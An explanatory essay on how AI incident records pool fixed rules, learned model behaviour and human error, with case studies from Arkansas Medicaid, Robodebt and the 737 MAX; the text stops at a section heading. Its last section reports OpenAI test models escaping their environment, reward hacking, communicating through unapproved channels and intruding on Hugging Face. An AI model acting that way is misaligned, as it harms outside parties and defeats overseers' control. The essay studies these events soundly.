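# How misclassified incidents distort the evidence about AI failures

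## What counts as an AI failure, and three causes that share the name

Journalists and many researchers usually use "AI failure" to mean an event in which an artificial intelligence system has some part in causing harm. The term covers events that have little else in common. A welfare office applies a formula that someone wrote years ago, and the formula underpays disabled claimants. A tired supervisor in a self-driving test car looks away from the road. A language model, a program trained on a very large body of writing to produce text, invents a court case, and a lawyer cites it before a judge. Each can lead to a headline about AI failing and become a database entry that researchers later count. People use those counts to argue about which AI risks are largest and whether failures grow as systems become more capable. The counts support such arguments only if the events had the causes that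 the arguments assume.

The welfare formula is a fixed (or hard-coded) rule, which is a formula, threshold or decision procedure that people wrote and the computer applies unchanged. The invented court case is learned behaviour, which a model acquired from training data or rewards rather than from a written rule. The supervisor's lapse is human error, a mistake by a person who designed, deployed, supervised or used a system. Human error often results from poor design, since few people can watch a screen for eight hours and still catch a fault that comes once a month. A bad fixed rule is in one sense a human mistake too, because a person wrote it, but it repeats on every case until somebody changes the code, while a lapse of attention happens to a particular person on a particular day.

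The remedies also differ. Anyone with access to a fixed rule can read it, find the faulty line and correct it. Engineers usually can't read a model's learned behaviour directly, so they have to infer it from tests. The common remedy is more training, which may also change other behaviour.

Many real systems mix all of these. Suppose a welfare agency screens claims for fraud. Engineers train a classifier, a model that sorts cases into categories, on past investigations to score each new claim from 0 to 1. A manager decides that every claim scoring 0.7 or more goes to a human reviewer, because that threshold yields about as many cases as the office can handle. The reviewer either releases the payment or stops it. A woman who has moved house three times in a year applies. The classifier has learned from the old files that frequent moves are associated with fraud, and it scores her claim at 0.74.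 The reviewer has two hundred files to clear that day and confirms the flag without opening hers, which stops her payment.

Learned behaviour produced the score, a fixed rule turned the score into a referral, and human error let the referral stand. She would have been paid if the score had been 0.6, the threshold had been 0.8, or a reviewer had opened the file. A reporter who writes that AI cut off her benefits is not wrong. But an analyst who files the case under "biased model" leaves out the rule and the human error, both of which the agency could fix, and one who files it under "staff error" leaves out the model.

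### What the AI Incident Database records

Much of the research on AI failures draws on the AI Incident Database (AIID), a free public archive to which anyone may submit a report. Its founder, McGregor, modeled it on aviation's accident records and the numbered public list of software security flaws, as he explains in *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (2020). He wanted product managers and engineers to be able to look up what had gone wrong when others deployed similar systems. The reports come from the popular, trade and academic press, and editors group all reports of one event under a single incident number. By June 2023 the archive held more than 2,500 reports on over 540 incidents, according to *Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET).

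The AI Incident Database's editors described its first thousand or so reports as "intentionally broad in nature", and their examples included a stock-market "flash crash" set off by a trading algorithm. Incident number 3 covers the crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX airliners. McGregor noted that people disagreed about how far technical or human factors were to blame, and he did not try to settle the disagreement. He gathered the conflicting reports in one place and left outside groups to add their own classifications. That policy is sensible for an archive, but it means that an incident number does not establish what caused the event.

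The current *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, October 2026) defines an AI incident as an event of alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system is "implicated". A system is implicated if it played an important role in the chain of events, even if it was not the main cause. Near harm means that something outside the system prevented the harm. For example, a robot that behaves dangerously until a worker cuts the power counts as near harm, but one that detects its own fault and shuts down usually does not.

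To decide whether a system is implicated, editors apply a but-for test. They exclude an event if the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system. Atherton and McGregor give the example of a company whose AI programme exposes employee data because of ordinary faulty access controls. AI played no part in the leak, even though it was the purpose of the programme.

The test works well for removing stories where AI was incidental, but it cannot sort the causes of the events it includes. The imagined fraud system passes, and its classifier, threshold and reviewer would each pass if an editor tested them separately. Atherton and McGregor warn that "implicated" does not mean anyone has proved a technical defect, and that a record's title is not a finding of technical causation. Reading the database as a list of malfunctioning models therefore goes against its own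 instructions.

### Whether human-written rules count as AI

The but-for test also presupposes a definition of an AI system. Atherton and McGregor define AI by whether a machine can predict, classify, perceive, recognise patterns, reason, or handle language, regardless of how engineers gave it the ability. Under their definition, an AI system is the whole arrangement in which such abilities play a meaningful role, and it may include rules, databases, mechanical parts and human operators. Human-written rules can therefore be part of an AI system. On a natural reading, they can also qualify on their own if they do the predicting or classifying, since the guide does not exclude them. The AI Incident Database's *Defining an "AI Incident"* concedes that there are no "clear lines differentiating algorithms, intelligence, and the harms" they may cause, and leaves decisions about which incidents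 to admit to a growing set of editorial rules.

Governments mostly start from the definition of an AI system by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mainly wealthy countries. Its members approved the present version in November 2023, and the OECD (2024) followed with an explanatory memorandum. The definition covers machine-based systems that infer from their input how to generate outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. A system built on human-written rules can qualify if it draws inferences from them, because the OECD accepts models "developed manually or automatically" and counts symbolic systems, which reason over explicit descriptions that people may have written. The OECD leaves open whether a plain formula infers anything.

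*Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) traces most definitions of AI in standards and regulations back to the OECD's, and concludes that successive revisions "compounded rather than resolved" the ambiguities.

The European Union's AI Act uses nearly the same wording, but its preamble says the definition should not cover systems "based on the rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations". The European Commission tried to make this workable in its *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025). The guidelines exclude fixed human-programmed rules, spreadsheets, database queries and a chess program that searches possible moves and scores positions by a hand-written method. They include early expert systems for medical diagnosis, in which programmers encoded doctors' knowledge and an inference engine drew conclusions from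 a patient's symptoms.

The principle behind these examples is hard to find. The chess program and the diagnostic system both apply predefined rules to new situations. The Commission lists search methods among the techniques that qualify, yet it excludes the chess program, which is a search method. A later paragraph mentions "certain non-AI medical device expert systems", so some medical expert systems count as AI and others don't. Lawyers complained about this when the draft came out. Data Protection Report's *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025) found no obvious logic in the examples and described the contradictions about human-defined rules as "replicated and magnified". The final text of July 2025 keeps the problem. It also excludes some systems that learn from data, if a basic statistical rule such as predicting the average would perform as well, so the legal definition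 does not separate written rules from learned ones. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation.

CSET's Hoffmann and Frase, by contrast, left "AI" undefined in their general framework for studying AI harm, because academic definitions depend on how a system works inside, which public incident reports seldom reveal. They ask each organisation that uses the framework to supply a definition suited to its own question. For CSET's own work on the AI Incident Database, they defined AI narrowly as the capability of machines to learn and to perform functions that typically require human intelligence. This definition excludes "statistical, rule-based, or theoretically derived algorithms". If an annotator cannot tell whether a system is AI or an expert rules system, the database's field definitions call for the answer "maybe".

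Three kinds of system show how far apart these positions are.

| | Formula written by people | Expert system that reasons over encoded knowledge | Model trained on data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atherton and McGregor (AIID guide) | Yes, if it predicts or classifies | Yes | Yes |
| OECD | Unclear, since the system must infer | Yes | Yes |
| European Commission | No | Usually | Yes, apart from very simple predictors |
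| Hoffmann and Frase (CSET's AIID taxonomy) | No | No, or "maybe" in doubtful cases | Yes |

The left-hand column matters most for incident counts, and Hoffmann and Frase describe a real case that belongs there. For decades, American doctors estimated kidney function with an equation that included a race multiplier. A 2019 study in one hospital system showed that the equation understated the risk to African-American patients. The case has an entry in the AIID. Hoffmann and Frase agree that the formula is directly linked to harm, but conclude that this was not an AI harm because the formula is not an AI system.

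### Presence, cause and kind of failure

A label on an incident record may indicate whether AI was present, whether it caused the harm, or what kind of failure occurred. CSET's annotators record the first two in separate fields. Hoffmann and Frase insist on this separation because their framework requires a clear chain of events linking the AI's own functioning to the harm, not just the presence of AI in a system that did harm.

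One example is a driverless metro train that crashed into a wall in Delhi in 2017. The train ran on AI, but it crashed because staff had failed to apply the brakes after a maintenance check. In the reverse case, the kidney equation caused harm but was not AI by CSET's definition. When a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, AI was present and contributed to the harm, because the car's model was poor at classifying jaywalkers as pedestrians and so recognised her late. That does not establish whether the model's error was the only one. All three events have entries in the AI Incident Database (AIID), and CSET notes on its page there that some incidents in the database do not meet its definition of AI harm.

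Official definitions of an AI incident depend mainly on whether an AI system was present and caused harm, and they allow the causal link to be loose. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* defines an "AI incident" as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm to health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment, and an "AI hazard" as an event that could plausibly lead to such harm. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) presents this alongside several other definitions. Both the OECD and the EU's AI Act include harm that follows "directly or indirectly", though the Act's "serious incident" requires more serious harm, such as death or an irreversible disruption of infrastructure. Because "use" counts as well as "malfunction", a person who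 misuses a system that works perfectly can cause an AI incident. The AIAAIC Repository, another public collection, defines an incident as a sudden event that becomes public and causes or might cause harm. This definition does not mention AI.

California's SB 53, a law on the most capable models, is an exception. Its definition of a "critical safety incident", which must be reported by law, covers harm from catastrophic risks, loss of control that injures or kills, and injury or death after someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that training produced). It also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially raises catastrophic risk. A formula for calculating benefits could not meet that last description. New York has adopted the same definition in its RAISE Act.

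To identify the kind of failure, researchers need a classification of causes, and one exists for the AIID. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) describes the Goals, Methods and Failures taxonomy, in which annotators record what a system was for, which techniques it used and which technical faults lay behind the event, and distinguish what is known from what is only likely. This is close to what researchers would need to separate fixed rules from learned behaviour. However, Sidhu and colleagues report that nobody has applied this or any other taxonomy to the whole database. They also note that technique-based categories drawn up before the transformer, the design behind today's language models, would now put most incidents under "other". The AIID can therefore show that editors judged an AI system to be implicated in every recorded incident, but for many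 incidents it does not record the kind of failure.

### Coding error and pooling

A label can mislead in two ways, and critics of incident data often confuse them. One is a coding error, meaning a label that is wrong by the database's own definition. Recording the leak of employee data described above as an AI incident would be a coding error, and a second editor could show this using the same guide. The Delhi crash may be another example. An ordinary train with its brakes off would probably have hit the wall too, so the event seems to fail the but-for test. However, the 2026 guide governs new entries by default, and an older record may have been correct under the looser practice at the time.

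Pooling means counting events with different causes under one label that correctly applies to all of them but is too broad for the conclusion someone draws. The kidney equation is an example. Estimating how well a kidney works is a kind of prediction, so an AIID editor can admit the case under the rules. A researcher studying whether automated calculation harms patients should include it, but one studying whether models pick up racial bias from their training data without anyone choosing it should not. Researchers fitted the equation to patient data, which determined the size of the race multiplier, but people chose to make race a visible term in the formula, and doctors then applied the formula unchanged.

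So nobody can find pooling by auditing a database against its guide, because every record may pass while the total is still the wrong number for a given argument. Editors can correct a coding error once for everyone, but each analyst has to undo pooling by splitting the records by cause before counting them. Here, "misclassification" covers both problems when they misstate the cause of an event. The commentator timobrien, in *Not Everything is AI*, calls the conflation of AI with traditional software "shockingly common, even among experts". That is one reader's impression rather than a measurement, but it describes pooling far better than careless data entry.

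### The argument for a wide net

Some researchers pool different kinds of failure on purpose. In *Classification Schemas for Artificial Intelligence Failures*, Scott and Yampolskiy (2019) point out that what counts as AI keeps changing. Few vendors want the label during lean periods, known as AI winters, but nearly all want it during a boom. Techniques also lose the name once they become commonplace, and the paper quotes the AI pioneer John McCarthy: "As soon as it works, no one calls it AI any more." A record limited to what is called AI this year would therefore be shaped by fashion. To avoid this, Scott and Yampolskiy "cast a wide net". They admit that some of their examples may look no different from ordinary software failures, but include them because they think such software is close enough to AI to indicate how AI might fail.

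The category is broad enough to include the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients overdoses in the 1980s, and an industrial robot that killed its operator in 1984. In a single paragraph on the immaturity of AI, Scott and Yampolskiy list a design flaw in Intel chips, although they had earlier excluded hardware from the paper's scope. The same paragraph lists a digital exchange that lost $137 million when the only person with the master password died, and Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that began posting racist messages within hours of learning from Twitter users.

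Changes in what people call AI are a good reason not to sort failures by whether anyone called the system AI, but a much weaker reason not to sort them by cause. Relabeling a system doesn't change whether people chose the terms of its rule or a model found its own in training data. The kidney equation was a fixed rule in the decades when nobody would have called it AI, and it remains one.

The remaining claim, that ordinary software failures foreshadow AI failures, assumes that the two resemble each other. Sometimes they do. Poor testing, warnings that managers ignore and decisions that nobody can appeal do damage whether the system is a formula or a neural network, so a researcher who studies how organisations deploy machines can learn from the Therac-25. The resemblance is much weaker in how faults arise. A model may learn to score well in training without doing the task its developers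 intended, and the case of the dead man's password is no evidence of how often that happens or whether it becomes more common as models improve. The resemblance has to be shown for each type of failure, but Scott and Yampolskiy mostly assume it.

A better argument for breadth is that the information needed to identify the cause is often missing. Hoffmann and Frase observe that reports in the AIID often lack technical detail because developers rarely publish it. An editor who admitted only proven cases of learned behaviour would reject many real ones, and the companies that disclosed least would have the cleanest records. It also makes no difference to the person whose payment stops whether a formula or a model stopped it. These seem good reasons to include doubtful cases, but editors can still record the cause, entering "unknown" where necessary. Scott and Yampolskiy classify each failure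 by its consequences, the degree of human intent, how preventable it was and the stage of development at which the fault entered. None of these categories records whether the behaviour that failed was written or learned, so later readers cannot use the scheme to separate the chatbot from the password.

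## Case studies of fixed rules recorded as AI failures

Like the kidney equation, a written formula from Arkansas has an entry in the AIID. The state began using it in 2016 to calculate how many hours of home care disabled and elderly people could receive. Lawsuits made the formula's workings public, so anyone can compare what the computer did with later accounts of it.

### How Arkansas calculated hours of care

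Medicaid, the US public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, pays for aides who help people get out of bed, wash and eat. Until 2016 a nurse visited each Arkansas applicant and judged how many hours they needed. The Arkansas Department of Human Services' *Court Ordered Information* says federal officials approved a new programme, ARChoices, on the understanding that the state would use "an objective tool" to allocate hours. Nurses still asked the more than 280 questions, but a computer now turned the answers into hours. Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, had received 56 hours a week for years. Her condition had not improved, but in 2016 the computer gave her 32, as Lecher reported in *What happens when an algorithm cuts your health care* (2018).

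The software scored about 60 of the answers, on topics such as fever, weight loss, ventilator use and how much help a person needed to eat. It then followed a flowchart to place the person in one of 23 "Resource Utilization Groups", each with a fixed number of weekly hours. For some people, scoring three instead of four on a single item removed dozens of hours a month.

InterRAI, a nonprofit coalition of health researchers, designed the rule's flowchart, and state officials chose the hours for each group. *ARChoices*, a briefing by the Legal Aid of Arkansas lawyers who sued the state, reports that the department admitted in court documents that it had lost the data on which it based those hours.

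It is slightly harder to say whether anything in the system was learned, because the groups did come from data. In *A RUG-III Case-Mix System for Home Care*, Bjorkgren, Fries and Shugarman took a classification from nursing homes and refined it on 804 people in Michigan's home-care programmes. They reported that the resulting model explained 33.7 per cent of the variation in the daily cost of care. Canada's version, described in CIHI's *Resource Utilization Groups III Home Care (RUG-III-HC)*, also has 23 groups, so the Arkansas formula very probably descends from the Michigan study. In a related paper, *Case-mix adjustment and efficiency measurement*, Björkgren, Fries and colleagues (2004) built groupings with Automatic Interaction Detection, a statistical technique that repeatedly splits people by whichever answer best separates high costs from low. If the researchers drew the home-care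 groups in the same way, the technique suggested some of the branches.

But the researchers then wrote the branches down as a formula that fits on 16 to 20 printed pages, and nothing in the published accounts suggests that the software adjusted itself to the people of Arkansas. It was a fixed rule derived from statistical analysis, much like the kidney equation.

The faults came to light at a federal trial in October 2016. Kevin De Liban, a Legal Aid lawyer, asked Brant Fries, the Michigan professor who developed the flowchart, to work out by hand which group a client named Ethel Jacobs belonged in. After a break, a lawyer for the state admitted that the software had used the wrong calculation. The vendor, the Center for Information Management, had installed a version of the formula that did not account for diabetes. It had also miscoded cerebral palsy, which produced wrong results for hundreds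 of people, in most cases lowering their hours.

### What the 19 per cent measures

*The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025), a CSET report, presents the Arkansas case as an "AI failure", a category that covers errors, malfunctions, declining performance and biased output. Hoffmann writes that calculations were incorrect for "more than 19%" of beneficiaries because of errors involving diabetes and cerebral palsy. The report's only source for this account is the AIID's entry on the case, which archives Lecher's article.

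The article's figure is narrower, because Fries told the state in a report that leaving out diabetes alone had negatively affected about 19 per cent of beneficiaries. The cerebral palsy mistake was additional, so "more than 19%" is a fair way to combine the two. But Fries denied that leaving out diabetes was an error. He called the choice between the versions "a very, very marginal call", and in his report he rated the one that counts diabetes only a "slightly better" match for Arkansas. He was defending his own system, but New York also used the version without diabetes, and the vendor's president stood by it while conceding that cerebral palsy was "an error on our part". The cerebral palsy fault is therefore the only one that everyone involved accepts as a mistake. The Markup (2020) combined the two and wrote of "hundreds of people", which is hard to reconcile with 19 per cent of a programme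 that served about 8,000, or roughly 1,500 people.

Neither figure accounts for most of the lost care. A state review in May 2016 found that 47 per cent of beneficiaries, roughly 4,000 people, had lost hours. Nineteen per cent of the 8,000 beneficiaries is about 1,500. Even if all of them lost hours, and several hundred more did because of cerebral palsy, well over a thousand people got less care because the formula worked as written. The state says that many others gained hours, though it produced no data on how much. De Liban told Lecher that the larger problem was that people weren't getting enough help in general. The flowchart determined who should get more care than others, but officials decided how much each person got. A reader of CSET's account would think a malfunction caused all the cuts, when many of them resulted from a budget policy.

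The courts did not find that the formula malfunctioned either. In *Ledgerwood et al v. Gillespie* (2016), the US District Court for the Eastern District of Arkansas rejected the claim that the state's programme lacked ascertainable standards, but ruled for Jacobs on the claim that the state had not properly notified her of the change. When setting the lawyers' fees, the judge later called the standards claim "the core of the case".

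The 2017 order in *Ledgerwood et al v. Gillespie*, from the US District Court for the Eastern District of Arkansas, also records that the state had to make "a substantial renovation and expansion of the notice".

In a separate state case, seven beneficiaries alleged cuts averaging 43 per cent, according to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017). A judge barred the formula in May 2018 because the department had adopted it with too little public notice. The department then readopted the same formula through an emergency rule, and the state's Supreme Court ruled five to two that this complied with the order, the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported.

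### How the formula became an AI incident

Lecher's article calls the system an algorithm throughout, as does the description of Incident 110 in the AI Incident Database. But the database's line about who was responsible alleges that interRAI "developed an AI system". Other records use the same sentence with different names, so the phrase looks like a template rather than an editor's judgement about Arkansas. In *Medicaid Home-Based Care*, one of the plaintiffs' lawyers later wrote that national coverage had highlighted "the problems of AI-based decision-making".

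Arkansas also appears in a second record. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 603* is based on a single Guardian article from 2021, groups Arkansas with Idaho, Missouri and several other governments, and again lists Tammy Dobbs among the people harmed. An automated classifier labeled the main cause "AI" and the type of risk "lack of capability or robustness". For Incident 110, a classifier chose "loss of human agency and autonomy" as the main type of risk, and according to the database, no person has corrected it. An analyst counting incidents by risk category would therefore count the same formula in two categories.

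Incident 110, the Arkansas case, meets the AI Incident Database's own definition of AI because sorting people by need is a kind of classification. Counting it alongside faulty neural networks therefore groups different kinds of systems together but does not misclassify it. If CSET still excludes rule-based algorithms from its definition of AI, however, it misclassifies the Arkansas case by presenting it as an AI failure. This matters because Hoffmann cites single-purpose systems in arguing that harm correlates only weakly with capability.

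Simple checks could have caught the software faults. Comparing the vendor's version with interRAI's more widely used one would have revealed the missing diabetes items, and Fries found the wrong result for Jacobs by working through one person's answers. But according to Legal Aid of Arkansas, the director of the responsible division and his senior staff testified that they did not understand the formula and knew nobody in the department who could explain it. Of 196 people who appealed at one stage, only nine won, mostly on procedural grounds.

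A more capable computer would have applied the same miscoded rule. The Michigan model left two-thirds of the variation in cost unexplained, so a better predictor might have placed some people in more suitable groups. Officials would still have decided how many hours each group received.

### Idaho, Missouri and Nebraska

Idaho, one of the governments in Incident 603, built its own formula for care budgets. When the state introduced it around 2011, some people's funds fell by as much as 42 per cent, and officials refused to disclose the calculation, saying it was a trade secret. Lecher reports that the state had relied on deeply flawed data, discarding most of it and using the rest. A federal court held that the notices sent to recipients violated due process because they did not explain the reductions, according to its *Memorandum Decision & Order* (2016).

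Unlike the cerebral palsy mistake in Arkansas, Idaho's problem began before anyone wrote the final rule. A more sophisticated model fitted to the same remaining data would have had the same problem, which might have been harder to detect. Checking the data and letting outsiders see the formula would both have helped.

Missouri published a draft of its eligibility formula and invited comments. An outside audit then found that 66 per cent of a sample of people already receiving care would lose their eligibility, according to a researcher interviewed in the Connecticut Hospital Association's *Daily News Clip* (2025). Officials said they hadn't intended this. They revised the rule, and when it took effect they expected 8 to 9 per cent to lose eligibility. This is one researcher's recollection, but it is the clearest example here of people reading and testing a written rule before it could do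 harm.

The AI label is still spreading to these systems. In September 2026, NBC News reported that Nebraska was using "an algorithm called InterRAI" to cut funding for disabled people. KFF Health News' summary, *Nebraska Pioneers AI Program To Remove Medicaid Funding For Residents With Disabilities* (2026), called the algorithm an "AI program" in its headline but gave no new information about how it worked. Nearly 900 people had lost funding. One of them, Nicholas Bessey, had his annual budget cut from $194,279.86 to $126,437.19. He disputed some of the answers in his assessment, but the state upheld the cut because he had not shown that changing any of them "would affect his funding level", according to the petition published by the National Health Law Program (2026). Showing this requires knowing how the answers determine funding. In August the state said it would seek an independent evaluation,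 according to Nebraska DHHS's *DHHS to Pursue RFP Process for interRAI Evaluation* (2026).

### Robodebt, vaccine points, MCAS and the flash crash

Fixed rules outside health care budgets have failed in much the same way. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which the AIID records as Incident 57, looked for people who had been overpaid benefits. It divided a person's annual income from tax records evenly among the year's 26 fortnights, although entitlement depended on what the person earned in each one. A woman might earn A$26,000 in the first half of the year, lose her job, and claim benefits in the second half while truthfully reporting no income. Averaging would make it look as if she earned A$1,000 in every fortnight, including the 13 in which she earned nothing, and the government would send her a debt notice.

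Officials chose this method, and government lawyers had warned in 2014 that it did not fit the law. The government eventually agreed to refund about 470,000 debts. Reading the rule was enough to find the fault. No machine, however intelligent, could have worked out fortnightly earnings from an annual total without other records such as payslips.

In December 2020, Stanford's hospitals used a points formula to decide which staff would get the first Covid-19 vaccines. It gave points for age and for the risks attached to a person's job and department. Resident doctors, who are mostly young and rotate between departments, scored low, and only seven of more than 1,300 were selected for the first 5,000 doses. Hospital leaders blamed the algorithm, though people had chosen every term in it. Counting the selected staff by occupation before announcing the list would have exposed the result. A resident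 shown the list, or a system that understood hospital work, might also have noticed the omission.

The Boeing 737 MAX crashes, Incident 3 in the AIID, show how a fixed rule can fail when its input is false. The aircraft's flight-control software, MCAS, pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the wing was meeting the air at too steep an angle. Boeing's engineers let it rely on one sensor, although the aircraft carried two, and activate repeatedly after pilots corrected it. False readings triggered it on two flights, in 2018 and 2019, and both planes crashed, killing 346 people. Boeing later changed the software to compare the two sensors and limited how often and how strongly it could intervene. The original design could not check whether its input was plausible, but engineers added that ability with a few more written rules. Testing the software with a failed sensor, and with pilots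 who had not been told what to expect, would have addressed the danger more directly than training a model.

The 2010 flash crash is Incident 28. Partnership on AI's *When AI Systems Fail*, which announced the database, listed "a trading algorithm causing a market 'flash crash'" first among its examples of failures. US market regulators traced much of the selling to a program that a large investor was using to sell 75,000 futures contracts. The program targeted 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. Other automated traders rapidly passed the contracts among themselves, which raised the volume and made the program sell faster as the market fell.

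A price limit in the selling rule would have slowed the fall. Another fixed rule, an automatic five-second pause on the futures exchange, stopped it. The case is less clear than Robodebt because many firms' private algorithms took part, some of which may have used learned components, and people still dispute how much the one selling program contributed. Recording the cause as "a trading algorithm" is therefore too simple, while recording it as "AI" would be a guess about what the other firms' algorithms contained.

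Lists of AI failures also often include the Soviet false alarm of 1983, but it is harder to use as an example of a fixed rule failing. Accounts agree that satellites registered sunlight reflected from clouds as missile launches and that the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the warning false. They contain too little detail about the detection software to establish which rule failed, or whether the sensors were the main cause.

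### The same redress whatever the technique

People who lose care or money because of a formula may reasonably reply that the distinction between fixed rules and AI doesn't matter to them. Dobbs needed someone to help her out of bed whether a flowchart or a neural network set her hours. Hoffmann makes a practical version of this argument, calling on organisations that deploy such systems to provide complaint procedures with human review, because some failures will happen even under good regulation and few people can afford to go to court.

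Arkansas's next system supports this view. According to the lawyer's account in *Medicaid Home-Based Care*, the state replaced its formula with a system that was "less technically complex" but still used algorithms. The new system found 30 per cent of the people on the programme ineligible for any care, and many had their care cut before they could appeal. Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Arkansas DHS agrees to pay $460,000 to settle case over in-home care* (2023) reports that three people who lost their care while their appeals were pending shared in the settlement. A law that gave appeal rights only to people harmed by AI might have left them out, and it would give agencies a reason to describe their systems as ordinary software.

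The argument therefore supports giving everyone notice, reasons, a human review and continued benefits during an appeal. It also supports collecting fixed rules and trained models in the same archive, if the purpose is to find people who need help. It does not establish that every decision should return to human judgement. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS told to apply disabled care tool* reports that Arkansas officials said nurses' discretion invited favouritism, though recipients pointed to a lack of evidence for this, and that a federal official told the state it could not let nurses use discretion in allocating hours.

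People have the same right to redress whether a fixed rule or a trained model harmed them, but the two kinds of failure are not equivalent as evidence. The cerebral palsy mistake does not show how often trained models learn the wrong thing, or whether larger models do so more often. How an appeal should work also depends partly on the technique. A reviewer who has a written rule can recalculate one case, and if the rule is wrong, officials know to reopen every case it decided. In Arkansas, officials at first considered treating people who had not appealed as having waived their rights, although the department itself had not known about the software fault. With a trained model, a reviewer may need to test many similar cases to find out whether one bad decision is part of a pattern.

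### Why these cases cannot show how common the problem is

All these cases involve fixed rules because they come from a search for fixed rules that had been labelled as AI. They were also easier to document than most failures of trained models would be. A court can print a 16-page formula and ask its designer to apply it by hand, and a royal commission can explain income averaging in a paragraph. When a company keeps its model private and settles quietly, there is much less to examine. Choosing incidents with well-documented mechanisms therefore favours written rules, especially those used by public agencies that people can sue.

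Hoffmann's report linked 89 of 200 randomly sampled AIID incidents to AI failure, the category for which the Arkansas case is an example. One misclassified example is not enough to tell how many of those 89 involved fixed rules. Finding out would require checking how every system in a sample worked and recording how many cases remained unclear.

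## Case studies where human decisions and model behaviour both contributed

Knowing how a system worked does not always settle what kind of failure an incident was. In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and intruded on the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI has published a long technical account, and outside researchers have read over a thousand transcripts of the models' reasoning and actions. The two sides of the public argument agree on most of the dates but still disagree about whether the models or the managers failed.

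### How the label changed

Hugging Face announced the intrusion on July 16. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed the intrusion to "an autonomous AI agent system", meaning models that carry out long series of actions with software tools. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported that the company did not know at the time whose model it was, and Booth's *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (2026) reported that it had already gone to the police. An analyst who filed the event that week would reasonably have put it under criminal use of AI.

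Five days later, OpenAI said that the models were its own. It had been running them on ExploitGym, a test of how well models can exploit software flaws. OpenAI (2026) called the event a "security incident" in the headline of its announcement and an "unprecedented cyber incident" in the text. The next day, Deutsche Welle's *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026) opened by reporting that OpenAI had said its models "went rogue". The word "rogue" does not appear in OpenAI's announcement, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the event "a significant security incident" in the statement that Fatimah quoted.

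By late August OpenAI was using a third description. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) described the models' actions as misaligned, meaning that they departed from what the developers intended. It named four patterns: reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score in a way the task's designers did not intend; persisting with tasks that seemed impossible; communicating without permission; and taking over goals from other agents. OpenAI's later page, *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, also covers other incidents involving its agents. There, the company said it had first understood the event "primarily as a security issue" and now attributed it to misaligned strategies for solving hard tasks.

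The change was partly one of emphasis, since the July announcement had already mentioned a need for better alignment. But in July OpenAI also thought the models had broken in to steal test answers, and by August it knew that most of the agents involved already had the right answer and had carried on anyway. A database entry written on July 16, July 21 or August 26 could therefore have listed the cause of the same event as a criminal, a security hole or a trained model, respectively. Unless someone revised the entry, it would still list that cause.

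### The case for blaming managers

Most of the evidence against OpenAI's managers comes from the company itself. According to its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, an internal team noticed in late May that an agent was exchanging messages through an unapproved channel and that agents were reaching the internet when they should not have been. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert about suspicious activity inside the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym evaluation, and on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. A second alert on July 5 led responders to a serious compromise of an internal service. OpenAI took the service offline, made repairs and resumed its cybersecurity evaluations on July 7. The intrusion into Hugging Face began on July 11.

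Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* presented the early signals as warnings that the company missed or failed to act on. In the technical report, OpenAI conceded that some of these signals "could have" led to an earlier response, but in the accompanying blog post, published the same day, it wrote "should have".

Singh (2026) argued in *Detecting AI Agent Failures Is Not Enough to Govern Them* that calling the agents "rogue" treats their autonomy as the cause and obscures OpenAI's responsibility for the conditions that made the breach possible. OpenAI trained the agents to persist and gave them wide freedom in how they pursued a task, which Singh calls "delegated discretion". This argument is compatible with the models' behaviour also having contributed to the breach.

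In *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) describe a 64-day sequence of operational failures, from the first signs in May until OpenAI found the last active copy of the research model on July 29. They want investigators to start with managers' decisions and write that model outputs are "simply the result of processes and decisions made by humans".

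In one sense, earlier human decisions contribute to everything a trained model does, so their presence doesn't help to classify incidents. If they were enough to make an event a human failure, every AI failure would be one, and the Hugging Face intrusion would fall into the same category as Australia's Robodebt formula. But officials could read that formula and see what it would do, whereas nobody at OpenAI wrote an instruction to attack another company.

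Nguyen and colleagues also make the June 27 decision look worse than the evidence supports. Under that date, they say that about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. Those figures come from the outside investigation, which counted messages sent between July 8 and July 13 on a new message board that agents set up after OpenAI had cleared the old one. The on-call staff in June could not have seen those messages.

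Other versions of the argument leave out more detail. Bolt (2026), in *New Report Alleges That OpenAI's Rogue-AI Attack Was Actually a Human Failure*, published by the conservative site Townhall, called the event "human error, not a rogue AI attack". Higgins (2026), in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, rightly criticised some of the wilder claims about AI civilisations, but wrote that the agents were coordinating "as they were instructed to do". OpenAI and the outside investigators agree, however, that these agents were supposed to work in isolation.

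### What the outside investigators could examine

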